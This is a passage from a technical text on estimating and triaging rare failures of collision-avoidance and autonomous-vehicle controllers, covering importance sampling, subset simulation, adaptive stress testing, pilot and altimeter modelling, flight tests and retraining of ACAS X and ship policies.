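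If each run fails with probability $P$, the chance that all $n$ random runs are safe is $(1-P)^n$, which drops to 5% when $P$ is about $3/n$. This gives the limit stated earlier of about 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 safe runs. Showing at the same confidence level that $P$ is below one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure, or about 950 years on a single processor at ten seconds per run. If one run fails, the number of runs required rises to about 4.7 billion.

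### Sampling dangerous encounters more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by replacing the encounter model's distribution $p$ with another, $q$, in which failures are more common. It corrects for this by giving each run a weight:

$$w(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}, \qquad \hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{run } i \text{ fails}\}$$

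Suppose one pilot in 1,000 responds very late, a fifth of those encounters end in an NMAC, and all other encounters are safe. The true failure probability is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the tester would expect two failures, too few for a good estimate. If the tester instead makes half the pilots late, about 1,000 of the 10,000 runs fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 1,000 × 0.002/10,000 = 0.0002. Its relative standard error is about 3%, and plain sampling would need more than five million runs to match it.

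Now suppose the system also fails in every encounter with a particular crossing geometry. The encounter model generates this geometry once in 1,000 encounters, but the tester's $q$ generates it only once in a million. The true failure probability is now about 0.0012, six times as high. But there is a 99% chance that none of the tester's 10,000 runs includes the geometry, and the tester would then still report 0.0002 with a standard error of 3%. The standard error doesn't reflect the second failure region because it is calculated from the same runs that missed it. If the geometry did appear in one run with a prompt pilot, that run would have a weight of about 2,000 and raise the estimate to 0.2. Importance sampling is correct on average over many repetitions of the test, but a tester usually runs the test only once.

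A common safeguard is to draw some of the runs from the original encounter model. If half the runs come from that model, no weight can exceed 2, and 10,000 runs would include about five encounters with the crossing geometry. They would probably still include none from a failure region with a probability of one in a million.

### Moving towards the failures in stages

Choosing $q$ by hand requires knowing where the system fails. The cross-entropy method instead finds $q$ step by step. The tester runs a batch of encounters, picks those that came closest to failure, fits a new distribution to them, and draws the next batch from that distribution.

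For example, let $x$ be an intruder's vertical manoeuvre in standard deviations from the average, following a bell curve, and let the system fail when $x$ exceeds 4, which has a probability of about 0.00003. In the first batch, the most dangerous tenth of the runs lie above 1.28 and average 1.75. The tester centres the second batch on 1.75 without changing its spread. Its top tenth lie above 3.04, and their average, weighted back to the original distribution, is 3.32. The third batch, centred on 3.32, contains many failures, whose weighted average is 4.23. In a fourth batch, centred on 4.23, about 59% of the runs fail, and the tester uses their weights to estimate the probability of failure.

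Suppose the system also fails in a narrow pocket between −3.1 and −3.0, perhaps because the policy reverses its advice there, and that encounters just outside the pocket are safe by a wide margin. The pocket raises the true failure probability to about 0.0004. A first batch of 1,000 runs has about a two in three chance of missing the pocket. If it does, later batches move away from the pocket, and the final estimate is 13 times too low.

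In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) show how badly the cross-entropy method can perform. They simulated a car, driven by a hand-written model, crossing an intersection with one other vehicle. The disturbances were errors in the car's measurements of that vehicle at 23 moments. They made these errors large enough to produce a measurable number of collisions, then ran plain simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks to learn what the failures really looked like.

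When the other vehicle came from the same road as the car, 707.2 million plain runs produced 1,028 collisions, a rate of 1.45 in a million. The cross-entropy method produced none, so a probability estimate based on its runs would have been zero. When the other vehicle came from each of the other three roads, the method found collisions but scored only 0.24, 0.38 and 0.48 out of 1 for covering the full variety of real failures. Wang and colleagues attribute these results to the bell-shaped distribution that the method fits, which cannot represent scattered failures. Their own generator, a diffusion model that learns to turn random noise into dangerous measurement errors, scored between 0.43 and 0.90. However, importance sampling also requires the probability that the generator produces each run, which a diffusion model does not directly provide.

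### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Subset simulation replaces one rare event with a chain of more common ones. The tester defines levels $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ that come progressively closer to failure, with $F_m$ as the failure itself, and multiplies the probabilities of getting from one level to the next:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = P(F_1)\prod_{i=1}^{m-1} P(F_{i+1} \mid F_i)$$

In the vertical-manoeuvre example without the pocket, one run in ten exceeds 1.28. One in ten of the runs above each level exceeds the next, with further levels at 2.33, 3.09 and 3.72. About 32% of the runs above 3.72 exceed 4, so the probability of exceeding 4 is 0.1⁴ × 0.32, or about 0.00003. With 1,000 runs per level, the estimate takes about 5,000 runs and has a relative standard error of about 20% if the runs are independent. Plain sampling would need about 830,000 runs for the same precision.

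In practice, the runs aren't fully independent because the method makes new runs from existing ones. To get more runs beyond 1.28, it slightly changes one that is already there and keeps the change only if the new run is also beyond 1.28. A further random test, based on the encounter model, keeps likely runs more common than unlikely ones. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. Small changes also cannot move a run across a wide safe gap. If none of the first 1,000 runs lands in the pocket near −3, later levels will not find it either, and the estimate is again 13 times too low.

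In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) presented published testing methods to 21 practitioners at a car company. One method, by Ji and colleagues, learns a distribution of traffic situations from real car-following data and applies subset simulation to it. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques, but considered the large number of variables in a driving scenario a key limitation.

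### Turning a stress test into a probability

Adaptive stress testing on its own does not give the probability of a whole failure region. The 2023 method of Lipkis and Agogino uses the trained adversary to build the distribution $q$ for importance sampling. At each step, the method draws an ordinary disturbance $x_t$ from the encounter model. With probability 0.95, it then shifts this disturbance by the adversary's choice $x^*_t$. The weight of a run of $T$ steps is

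$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t)}{0.05\,p(x_t) + 0.95\,p(x_t - x^*_t)}$$

An experiment tested the method on a problem with a known failure probability. A small aircraft approaches a runway for ten steps while random gusts push it sideways, and it fails if it lands too far to the left or right. The aircraft makes no corrections, so the experiment tests the estimation method but not an avoidance system. The true failure probability is $4.023 \times 10^{-13}$. After 25,000 training runs and 10 million weighted runs, the estimate was $3.253 \times 10^{-13}$, or 19% too low, with a standard deviation of $1.378 \times 10^{-13}$. Plain sampling would need about 21 trillion runs for the same standard deviation.

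This saving may not carry over to aircraft encounters, which can have 50 steps rather than ten. Because the weights multiply, the variance of their product grows quickly with the number of steps. If each step's weight averages 1 with a variance of 0.1, independently of the others, the variance of the product is 1.6 after ten steps and 116 after 50. Estimating the average weight equally well would take about 73 times as many runs. The 5% share of ordinary disturbances limits each step's weight to 20, but the limit on the product over ten steps is $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion.

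The method can also miss whole failure regions. From any given start, an ideal adversary steers towards the most likely failure and away from the others. In the landing problem, a slight offset at the start makes either the left or the right side more likely, so random starts cover both. A failure that is never the most likely one from any start would rarely be sampled. Lipkis and Agogino also warn that an incompletely trained adversary consistently gives estimates that are too low, and they suggest using plain sampling for an independent upper limit. In the landing problem, 10 million plain runs without a failure would give a limit of 3 in 10 million, nearly a million times the estimate. Without the exact answer, a tester could not use those runs to rule out any value between the estimate and the limit.

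### Guarantees for a limited number of runs

A standard error is itself an estimate and can be badly wrong when few failures contribute to it. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived an upper limit on the failure probability that holds with a chosen confidence $1-\beta$ for any finite number of runs $N$. They draw a share $\alpha$ of the starting conditions from a region where failures are likely and the rest from the ordinary distribution, so no weight can exceed $W_{\max} = 1/(1-\alpha)$. The limit is

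$$\epsilon = \bar{Z} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{V}\ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\,W_{\max}$$

where $\bar{Z}$ is the importance-sampling estimate and $\hat{V}$ is the variance of the weighted results. If the method has missed a failure region, the last term keeps the limit high enough to allow for it.

The researchers tried it on two controllers that are not learned. In the first test, a car brakes behind another. They calculated a set of supposedly safe starting conditions for a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated one that brakes at only 3. The true collision probability was 0.00845, and the failures lay in a small area at the edge of the supposedly safe set. With ten times as many runs, the gap between the new limit and the true value shrank almost tenfold, compared with about threefold for the standard limit from plain sampling. This advantage eventually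 fades because some runs always come from the ordinary distribution and keep $\hat{V}$ above zero, so the middle term, which shrinks only about threefold for the same increase in runs, comes to dominate.

In the second test, a quadrotor with 12 state variables had to climb to a set height and stay within limits. With a million runs and a one-in-a-million chance of error allowed, the new method gave an upper bound of 0.0138 on the failure probability and the standard method gave 0.0143. The true probability was about 0.0137. The gain was small, partly because the likely failure region the researchers constructed left out some failures.

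Both systems failed in about 1% of cases, so these tests show little about very rare failures. At 95% confidence, the last term of the formula is at least $8.6/N$, however well the tester chooses the sampling distribution. Guaranteeing a failure probability of at most one in a billion would therefore take at least 8.6 billion runs, nearly three times as many as plain sampling would need if no run failed. Importance sampling can give a good estimate of a tiny probability with few runs, but proving that nothing was missed still takes far more.

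### One version of ACAS Xa, three encounter sets

The choice of encounters can change the result far more than sampling error does. *Adaptive Stress Testing* reproduces official results for ACAS Xa version 0.10.3 and TCAS version 7.1, although the paper's stress tests used an earlier ACAS Xa prototype, version 0.8.5. The last column below comes from the published rates.

| Encounter set | Encounters | NMACs per 10,000, TCAS | NMACs per 10,000, ACAS Xa | Reduction |
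|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.179 | 1.744 | 20.0% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.361 | 3.627 | 16.8% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 410.6 | 187.3 | 54.4% |

The paper prints a reduction of 19.57% for the first set, which does not match its own rates. Those give 19.96%.

LLCEM is MIT Lincoln Laboratory's correlated encounter model for US airspace. The table identifies the other sets only by name and size, but the high NMAC rates suggest that SA01 is weighted toward difficult encounters. The same version of ACAS Xa fails 107 times as often on SA01 as on LLCEM, which chance cannot explain. If all LLCEM encounters count equally, the rates correspond to about 1,300 NMACs with TCAS and 1,040 with ACAS Xa, so the 20% reduction has a standard error of only about three percentage points.

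Replacing 1% of the LLCEM encounters with SA01 encounters would roughly double the NMAC rate of ACAS Xa to 3.6 per 10,000, and would raise its reduction in NMAC rate compared with TCAS from 20% to 43%. ACAS Xa does better than TCAS on all three sets, but the size of its advantage is less certain.

A failure probability depends on both the system and the encounter model, so it is incomplete if the tester doesn't name the model. This also applies to neural networks. Bak and Tran's random tests found roughly 11 failures per million equal-altitude encounters, but that would be the rate in service only if real aircraft were equally likely to fly at every speed and angle.

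### Pilots and sensors are part of the model

The model also has to include pilots who do not follow advisories. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, describes the usual calculation. Testers simulate the encounters once with both crews responding and once with one crew ignoring its advisories, then combine the results:

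$$P(\text{NMAC}) = R\,P_{\text{both respond}} + (1-R)\,P_{\text{one does not}}$$

where $R$ is the probability that a pilot responds. This leaves out encounters in which neither crew responds. Radar data from around 20 large US airports put the response rate to climb and descend advisories at 62%, excluding parallel approaches. If crews decide independently, both respond in 38% of encounters, only one responds in 47%, and neither does in 14%.

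Omitting encounters in which neither crew responds can make the combined risk ratio much too low. Suppose the risk ratio is 1.6% when both crews respond and 12.5% when only one does, using the earlier estimates for TCAS with both aircraft equipped and with one equipped as stand-ins. The usual formula gives 5.7%. Including the encounters in which neither crew responds raises this to about 21%, because the system has no effect in them.

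Altimeter errors cause a similar problem. Equipment standards require 99.7% of errors to be within 135 feet at sea level and 285 feet at 40,000 feet, but both figures exceed the 100-foot vertical limit of an NMAC. Testers usually simulate the encounter with perfect altitudes and adjust the final vertical separation afterwards, so the avoidance system never reacts to a wrong altitude. The Dutch study instead included sensor errors and varying pilot responses in the simulation itself. It found that the usual method often underestimated the NMAC probability, and by more for a development version of ACAS Xa than for TCAS, so a conventional comparison would tend to overstate the newer system's advantage. Whether pilots responded affected the risk much more than which of the two systems they used.

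More simulation cannot make up for missing data about real traffic. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* describes simulated encounters equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours. A European adaptation of LLCEM generated them using over 12 million flight hours of radar data, or about one recorded hour for every 2,500 simulated. If a particular combination of manoeuvres occurs once in 100 million flight hours, the radar data have only about an 11% chance of containing it. The model may still generate it by combining features of other encounters, but how often it does so depends on the modeller's assumptions.

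If traffic changes, a tester can sometimes update the estimate without new runs. Suppose a new approach procedure raises one kind of encounter from 0.1% to 1% of the total. The tester can multiply the weights of the stored runs of that kind by ten and slightly reduce the weights of the others. This works only if the original test included enough of those encounters to show how the system handles them. If it included only three and all were safe, the estimated failure probability for that kind of encounter would still be zero after reweighting.

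## Deciding whether a failure found in simulation is real and avoidable

A failure probability counts every failing run, whatever caused it. To fix the system, an engineer needs to know which runs point to a fault in it, but a search can return too many to study individually. In one of the two experiments in *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) collected 4,093 collisions from 4,493 simulated drives. A tester can sort failures by checking whether each one happens again, whether any policy could have avoided it, whether the disturbances behind it are plausible, and whether it also occurs in a better simulator or on the real craft. Starting with the checks that take the least effort leaves few failures that need a flight test.

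### Does the run repeat?

Replaying a run with the same random seeds confirms that the record is correct, but it doesn't show how often the failure occurs. To find that out, the tester holds the conditions and disturbances that the search chose constant and lets everything else vary.

In the drone tests of Khatiri and colleagues, the drone could pass in one run and fail in the next with the same layout of boxes, because the sensors, the path planning and the simulator all added some randomness. The drone sometimes took a different route around the boxes, so the researchers simulated each layout nine or ten times. In one set of 21 layouts, the drone came within 1.5 metres of a box in 42 of 189 flights (22%). Three researchers labelled each flight as safe or unsafe and as steady or erratic, and they disagreed on 10.5% of the flights in this set, mostly borderline ones.

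The number of repeats depends on what the tester wants to know. If a test fails in a share $p$ of runs, seeing at least one failure with 95% probability takes

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

runs.

| Share of runs that fail | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |

Nine or ten repeats will usually catch a layout that fails in 30% of runs, but more than a third of the time they will miss one that fails in 10% of runs. If five of ten runs fail, the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is 24% to 76% (by the Wilson formula, which Khatiri and colleagues use for other proportions). If 50 of 100 fail, it is 40% to 60%. Ten repeats are therefore enough to tell layouts that nearly always fail from those that fail occasionally, but it takes about 100 to measure the failure rate to within ten percentage points.

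When estimating how often a layout fails, the tester should not count the run that the search found, because the search selected it for failing. If 1,000 layouts each fail in 1% of runs, simulating each once produces about ten failures. Repeating each of those ten layouts ten times would produce only about one more failure in 100 runs. The ten layouts are no more dangerous than the other 990, and the finding is that the system fails in 1% of runs on all of them.

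### Could any policy have avoided it?

The minimum-range calculation for a head-on encounter answers this question only for simple geometries. To classify thousands of varied collisions, the tester needs a label that a computer can assign.

Ghazal and colleagues used language models to write traffic scenarios in which two other cars manoeuvre around the car under test in the CARLA driving simulator. They label a collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment in its last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to the side or a clear distance ahead greater than

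$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + 1.5$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and $a$ is a braking deceleration of 6.5 metres per second squared. They tested CARLA's built-in autopilot, which is not learned, at two speeds. They also tried a learned controller, TransFuser, in the faster of the two set-ups.

| Controller | Collisions labelled avoidable |
|---|---|
| Autopilot, 60 mph | 39.8% |
| Autopilot, 48 mph | 80.3% |
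| TransFuser, 60 mph set-up | 84.1% |

The formula may explain part of the jump between the two speeds. Two seconds before hitting a stationary obstacle, a car at a steady 60 mph is 54 metres away and, by the formula, needs 57 metres to stop. At 48 mph, it is 43 metres away and needs only 37. Without free space to the side, every such collision would therefore be labelled unavoidable at 60 mph and avoidable at 48 mph, even if the obstacle had been in view for ten seconds. The other cars in these tests could move, so the real effect is less clear-cut. The avoidable share was about 31% at both speeds with PAFOT, an older search method that the researchers ran for comparison.

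The label can mark an unavoidable collision as avoidable, because it allows no reaction time and counts free space to the side even a tenth of a second before impact, when no car could get there. It can also make the opposite error, because it treats the car ahead as stationary. If that car is moving at 10 metres per second and the car under test at 60 mph, the gap two seconds before impact is 34 metres. The label requires 57 metres, although slowing to the other car's speed would take only 22 metres. Ghazal and colleagues say that they chose the thresholds themselves without external validation, and they regard an avoidable collision as only weak evidence of a flaw that engineers could correct.

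Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, judged whether collisions were avoidable by calculating how hard the vehicle would have had to brake. They tested a commercial self-driving truck's planner, which combines rules with optimisation and is not learned. A car cut in front of the truck while the search added errors to the car's perceived position. Nine of the 300 runs in one set ended in a collision. The researchers called four of these unavoidable because the required braking exceeded the truck's limit of 7 metres per second squared, and attributed the other five to the planner.

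On average, the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before the collision. If the car had only just entered the truck's lane, the label is fair. If the car was already there, harder braking would have prevented the collision until about a quarter of a second before impact, so the planner was at fault in those cases too.

A more direct check is to rerun the encounter with other manoeuvres, though hindsight can make this misleading. If an intruder flying level 300 feet above the ownship suddenly dives, an early climb might have avoided it, but the dive was unpredictable when the policy had to act. The tester can instead return to the moment of decision and simulate each manoeuvre against 1,000 continuations drawn from the encounter model. If the policy's choice leads to 60 NMACs and an early climb to 20, the choice was bad. If both lead to 20, the recorded collision was bad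 luck.

### Which disturbances caused it?

A search adds disturbances throughout a run, and some may be unrelated to the collision. For example, when Warner and colleagues used adaptive stress testing (AST) on the same truck, a collision required the perceived position of the car to shift left, but the trained network first shifted it right. They call this a known weakness of reinforcement learning and suggest changing the reward in future searches.

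A tester who already has the failures can use delta debugging, a method from software engineering, to remove disturbances that weren't needed to cause the collision. The tester resets a block of disturbances to their normal values and reruns the encounter. If the collision still happens, the block stays reset. Otherwise, the tester restores the block and tries resetting smaller parts of it.

For example, a run might contain 40 seconds of position errors, of which only those in seconds 29 to 32 matter. The collision still happens when the tester resets the first 20 seconds, so the tester discards those errors. Resetting seconds 21 to 30, or 31 to 40, prevents the collision, so the tester restores both and tries blocks of five seconds. This removes seconds 21 to 25 and 36 to 40. Testing the remaining ten seconds one at a time leaves the four that matter, after 17 runs in total. The tester can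 then shrink those four errors by bisection until the collision disappears. If outcomes vary at random, the tester needs to repeat each of the 17 runs several times.

When removing disturbances from a failed run, the tester has to replay the remaining recorded ones, because a trained network would generate new ones in response to the changed situation. The tester also has to check that the stripped run ends in the same kind of collision, since an early change can send the ownship on a different course and into a different failure. If either of two disturbances could cause the collision alone, the method keeps only one, and the order of the tests determines which.

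Stripping makes it easier to see which failures belong together. Warner and colleagues grouped 300 AST failures by using principal component analysis, which approximates the disturbances $\mathbf{x}$ in each run as an average plus a few shared patterns:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \boldsymbol{\mu} + c_1\mathbf{v}_1 + c_2\mathbf{v}_2 + \dots + c_k\mathbf{v}_k$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average over all runs, each $\mathbf{v}$ is a pattern of errors over time, and each $c$ is how strongly that pattern appears in a given run. Clustering these results revealed three failure modes. The researchers then used the formula to reconstruct a typical error sequence for each mode, and these sequences caused collisions again in every scenario tested. An engineer can therefore start with three examples instead of 300. The largest pattern values came just before the collision, which suggests looking there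 for the disturbances that matter.

There may be more than these three modes. All 300 failures came from one trained network, and Warner and colleagues warn that AST tends to converge on a single kind of failure. The first three patterns explained only about 40% of the variation in the errors along the road. Because the method groups errors rather than faults, two modes could trigger the same weakness in the planner.

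### Are the disturbances plausible?

The tester should remove any disturbances that the failure doesn't need before comparing the run with the disturbance model to judge how likely it is. Each unnecessary disturbance makes the run look less likely than the failure really is.

Warner and colleagues drew the position errors from a bell curve that widens with distance. For a car 50 metres ahead, the error along the road has a standard deviation of 2 metres. They set this spread to the worst performance that the requirements would allow, rather than measuring it on a real sensor. A collision within those limits shows that the requirements are too loose for this planner, even if the sensor on the truck is more accurate.

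A high failure rate is a poor guide to plausibility. In one set of tests, ordinary random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, and a diffusion model caused only nine collisions in 300 runs. The diffusion model's errors were about as likely under the error model as those in the random runs, whereas the errors from adaptive stress testing were far less likely. The comparison of likelihoods is approximate because runs that end in a collision are shorter.

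If the model treats errors as independent and normally distributed, the tester can divide each error by its standard deviation, square the results and add them up. For 100 steps with two errors each, the total in an ordinary run is about 200, give or take 20, so a total of 300 is implausible. But this check can miss a steady pattern. Shifting every sideways error to the left by half a standard deviation adds only about 25 to the total, which is unremarkable. The same shift moves the average sideways error five standard deviations of that average away from what the model predicts.

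Such a run may still be realistic. An altimeter, for instance, can be wrong by the same amount for a whole encounter, but a model that assumes independent errors would make that look almost impossible. The tester has to compare the run's error pattern with how the actual sensor fails before dismissing the run.

### Adding pilots, sensors and procedures

A failure that passes these checks, or a safe result, can still depend on something the simulator left out. In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve argues that a simulation has to include the pilots, the sensors and the way they interact with the avoidance system. His examples show what goes wrong when testers add altimeter errors after the simulation. The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, where he works, objects to this practice, as discussed under the estimation of failure rates.

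In one encounter, two aircraft with ACAS Xa are descending and only one pilot responds to advisories. Without sensor errors, the system advises that pilot to keep descending, then reverses the advice to a climb five seconds later, and the aircraft pass 1,376 feet apart vertically. The combined error of two altimeters has a standard deviation of about 76 feet. If a tester added this error only after the simulation, it would have to be nearly 17 standard deviations to turn the pass into a near mid-air collision (NMAC). But when Stroeve included sensor errors in the simulation, a small error in one run led the system to advise the pilot to descend faster instead of climbing, and an NMAC followed.

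*What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* used four sets of 50,000 simulated encounters in which the aircraft would come within NMAC range without a collision avoidance system. The table shows how much the estimated NMAC probability rose when the simulation included altimeter errors.

| Type of encounter | TCAS | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight paths | 0% | 0% |
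| Turns | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes in vertical speed | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

Stroeve suggests that the ACAS Xa developers may have tuned its tables too closely to simulations that added the errors afterwards. A simpler explanation for part of the difference may be that ACAS Xa started with far fewer NMACs than TCAS in these three kinds of encounter, so the same number of extra NMACs is a larger percentage increase. Either way, the result supports his recommendation that approval tests use different models from those used in design, because if both leave out the same thing, neither can reveal a weakness that depends on it.

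Pilots had a larger effect than sensors, and slow responses were sometimes worse than none. In another ACAS Xa encounter, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart vertically when both pilots responded normally and 450 feet apart when one ignored the advisories. When that pilot responded slowly instead, the result was an NMAC. The slow pilot had just begun to level off when the system reversed the advisory to a descent, while the other aircraft was already climbing. A test in which pilots respond either promptly or not at all would miss this failure.

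### Two aircraft that cannot pass each other

Stroeve also found a failure of ACAS Xu in which no aircraft come close to colliding. Besides collision advisories, ACAS Xu gives remote pilots guidance on staying well clear of other traffic, which applies earlier and at much greater distances. This guidance comes from the system's optimised tables, so it is learned in the same sense as the advisories.

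In one simulation, a remotely piloted aircraft followed the guidance while another crossed from its right at the same speed. The rules of the air require the first aircraft to give way. Its pilot turned away when the guidance required it and steered back towards the planned route as soon as the guidance permitted, which triggered the next warning. When the routes crossed at 90 degrees, the aircraft turned left and right three times before passing in front of the other one, and flew 5.1 kilometres farther than planned. At 45 degrees, it never got past the other aircraft and could not return to its route, although the two came no closer than 1.4 kilometres.

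When both aircraft followed the guidance, they pushed each other away and neither reached its destination. Computer scientists call this a livelock, in which two processes keep responding to each other without either finishing its task. Shortening the pilot's delay did not prevent the livelock. Flying faster prevented it but added 10.6 kilometres of travel.

The livelock is avoidable, because in one run with random delays and sensor errors the aircraft turned towards the other one and passed 1.8 kilometres behind it, although it broke the well-clear limits on the way. It is less certain how often the livelock would happen in practice, because Stroeve's simulated pilot follows the guidance strictly and always tries to return to the route. A real pilot might notice the pattern and ask air traffic control for a different course. A search for NMACs would have missed this failure, since the aircraft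 stayed more than a kilometre apart.

### What flight tests add

Flight tests show whether the simulator's pilots, sensors and aircraft behave like real ones. Katz and colleagues report that engineers flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests while developing ACAS Xa. The engineers used the data to correct and validate the simulation, learned what pilots thought of the alerts, and found several performance problems to fix.

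These flights could not measure the failure rate, because the engineers could fly only encounters in which the aircraft stayed safely apart throughout. Even if an NMAC had been possible in every encounter, 279 safe results would have shown only that the failure rate was below about 1.1%, with 95% confidence. To check a simulated collision safely in the air, a tester has to change it, perhaps by adding altitude between the aircraft and subtracting it from the data the system receives.

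The flights are much more informative about the simulator, because a tester can simulate each flown encounter and compare the two. If the alert times in simulation and flight typically differ by 2 seconds in either direction, a tester can estimate the average difference from 279 pairs to within about a quarter of a second. A simulator that consistently alerts one second too early would be easy to detect.

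NASA's flight tests support Stroeve's emphasis on people. In *Detect-and-Avoid*, Wang and Wu (2020) analyse scripted encounters flown in 2019 with an unmanned aircraft. The remote pilots' decisions and the intruder's manoeuvres were among the main reasons avoidance was ineffective. Companies are now flying similar tests. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* describes scripted encounters at an airport in Hollister, California, with prototype ACAS X hardware. Reliable Robotics shared the data with the committees that write the standards.

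Scripted flights include only situations that someone planned. Once a system is fairly mature, airline pilots can fly with it in normal traffic, mainly to show whether its alerts are acceptable. Such an evaluation of TCAS led its developers to raise the altitude below which it limits its alerts. A nine-month evaluation of ACAS Xa on flights across the United States showed that the tracking software needed adjustment and the logic for traffic alerts needed changes. The stress tests of the ACAS Xa prototype could not have revealed the problem with traffic alerts, because their simulator did not model how those alerts affect pilots.

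## Changing the system and testing it again

After confirming a failure region, engineers can retrain or retune the policy, add a fallback that takes over in that region, keep the system out of the conditions where it fails, or add a monitor that warns when a collision is developing. Each response has drawbacks, such as longer routes, more alerts, extra memory or fewer permitted uses. The tester then has to repeat much of the earlier work, because the new version may fail where the old one did not.

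### Training a ship policy on its own failures

Engineers usually respond to a neural network's failures by training it further, because it has no faulty rule they can correct. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* makes the search for failures part of the training. In each round, the search sets up 16 encounters, each with one other ship. For each encounter, it tries up to 320 versions of the other ship's movements to find one in which the current policy breaks the collision regulations. The other ship must obey the regulations, so that the policy is responsible for any breach.

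The 16 encounters replace the oldest 16 in a pool of 1,024, and the policy trains on random draws from the pool. The whole pool is replaced every 64 rounds, which keeps it close to the policy's current weaknesses. But the policy also stops training on encounters that it failed long ago and could start failing them again.

The researchers trained policies with three search algorithms, and a baseline policy on random encounters. They trained each one ten times from different random seeds. They tuned the training settings for the baseline and reused them for the others, which should favour the baseline, if anything. They then tested every policy on 10,000 random encounters and 10,000 hard ones taken from the training pools.

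| Share of encounters | Baseline, random | Trained on failures, random | Baseline, hard | Trained on failures, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A give-way rule applied | 21% | 33–38% | 66% | 47–50% |
| Policy obeyed it when it applied | 78.3% | 89–90% | 35.9% | 72–73% |
| No breach, whether or not a rule applied | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% | 57.6% | 87% |

After training on failures, breaches across all random encounters fell from 4.3% to about 3.5%. This is a smaller drop than the halving the second row suggests, because the new policies got into situations where a rule applied much more often. In the hard encounters, the share with a breach fell far more, from 42% to 13%.

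Training on failures also made the policies worse at reaching their destination. In random encounters they arrived only 44–47% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the baseline, and few operators would accept a ship that completes fewer than half its trips. The policies make wider detours, so some runs may reach the 20-minute limit before the ship arrives. Runs also end if the ships come too close, and the published results do not separate these two causes.

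### Why the old failures are a poor test

The hard encounters came from the pools of 30 training runs, so each policy had trained on only about a thirtieth of them, and memorising those could not raise its compliance from 36% to 72%. But the same search methods produced them all, using closely related policies as targets. A fairer test would run a new search against every finished policy, including the baseline, and compare how often the searches succeed. Each policy needs its own search because one trained against a different system may be less effective. For example, the ship search of Sitorus and colleagues caused far fewer collisions with a mirror-image system that it had not trained against.

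A retrained network can also pass the old tests while still having a failure region. Suppose a policy fails whenever it detects an intruder between 3,600 and 3,700 metres, and the tester has recorded failures at 3,620, 3,650 and 3,680. Training on those three runs might correct the advisory at those distances but leave it wrong at 3,635. The tester therefore has to trace the boundary of the failure region again.

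Using one test set repeatedly to choose between versions of a policy can also make the chosen version look safer than it is. Suppose engineers produce 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and test them all on the same 10,000 encounters. Each version should fail about 100 times, give or take 10. If the results vary independently, the best of the 20 will show about 81 failures, and the engineers will think they have cut the failure rate by a fifth. On fresh encounters, that version would fail about 100 times again. One remedy is to divide the encounters into three sets before any retraining: one for training, one for choosing between versions, and one that is not used until the choice is final.

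### Retuning ACAS X

The designers of ACAS X change its behaviour by changing the penalties and recomputing the table. If we ignore the option of waiting, the table advises a manoeuvre when

$$p_0 - p_1 > \frac{c_{\text{alert}}}{c_{\text{collision}}}$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the probabilities of a collision without and with the alert, and the two $c$ are the penalties. Take an invented kind of encounter in which the probability is 0.5% without an alert and 0.1% with one, a difference of 0.004. With penalties of 1 for an alert and 1,000 for a collision, the limit is 0.001, so the system alerts. In 10,000 such encounters it prevents 40 of 50 collisions, but 9,950 of the alerts go to crews who would have passed safely anyway. If the designers raise the alert penalty to 10, the limit becomes 0.01. The system then stays silent, and all 50 collisions happen.

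The real table also has penalties for strengthening and reversing an advisory, and Katz and colleagues stress that designers have to tune each one carefully. A surrogate model reduces the work by predicting how untried penalties would perform. TCAS was harder to retune because changing one rule could affect collision risk and alert rates in ways that were hard to predict, and even small changes needed extensive analysis. An ACAS X update is easier to install because the manufacturer only loads a new table, but it still needs a full evaluation. The table is computed backwards from the collision, so changing one penalty can change advisories many seconds earlier.

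The prototypes went through a series of numbered runs. The stress tests that found NMACs in 18 of 100 encounters used Run 13, so they do not show how later versions would behave. *Adaptive Stress Testing* reproduces official alert counts for version 0.10.3, which belongs to Run 15:

| In 293,101 simulated encounters | TCAS 7.1 | ACAS Xa 0.10.3 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts, counted by aircraft | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
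| Encounters where the aircraft crossed in altitude | 3,196 | 1,582 | 50% |
| Reversed advisories | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

ACAS Xa also had fewer NMACs than TCAS in every published encounter set, so the optimisation reduced both NMACs and alerts. Reversals fell slightly less than alerts did, so their rate rose from about 4.1 to 4.6 per 1,000 alerts.

### Falling back on the original table

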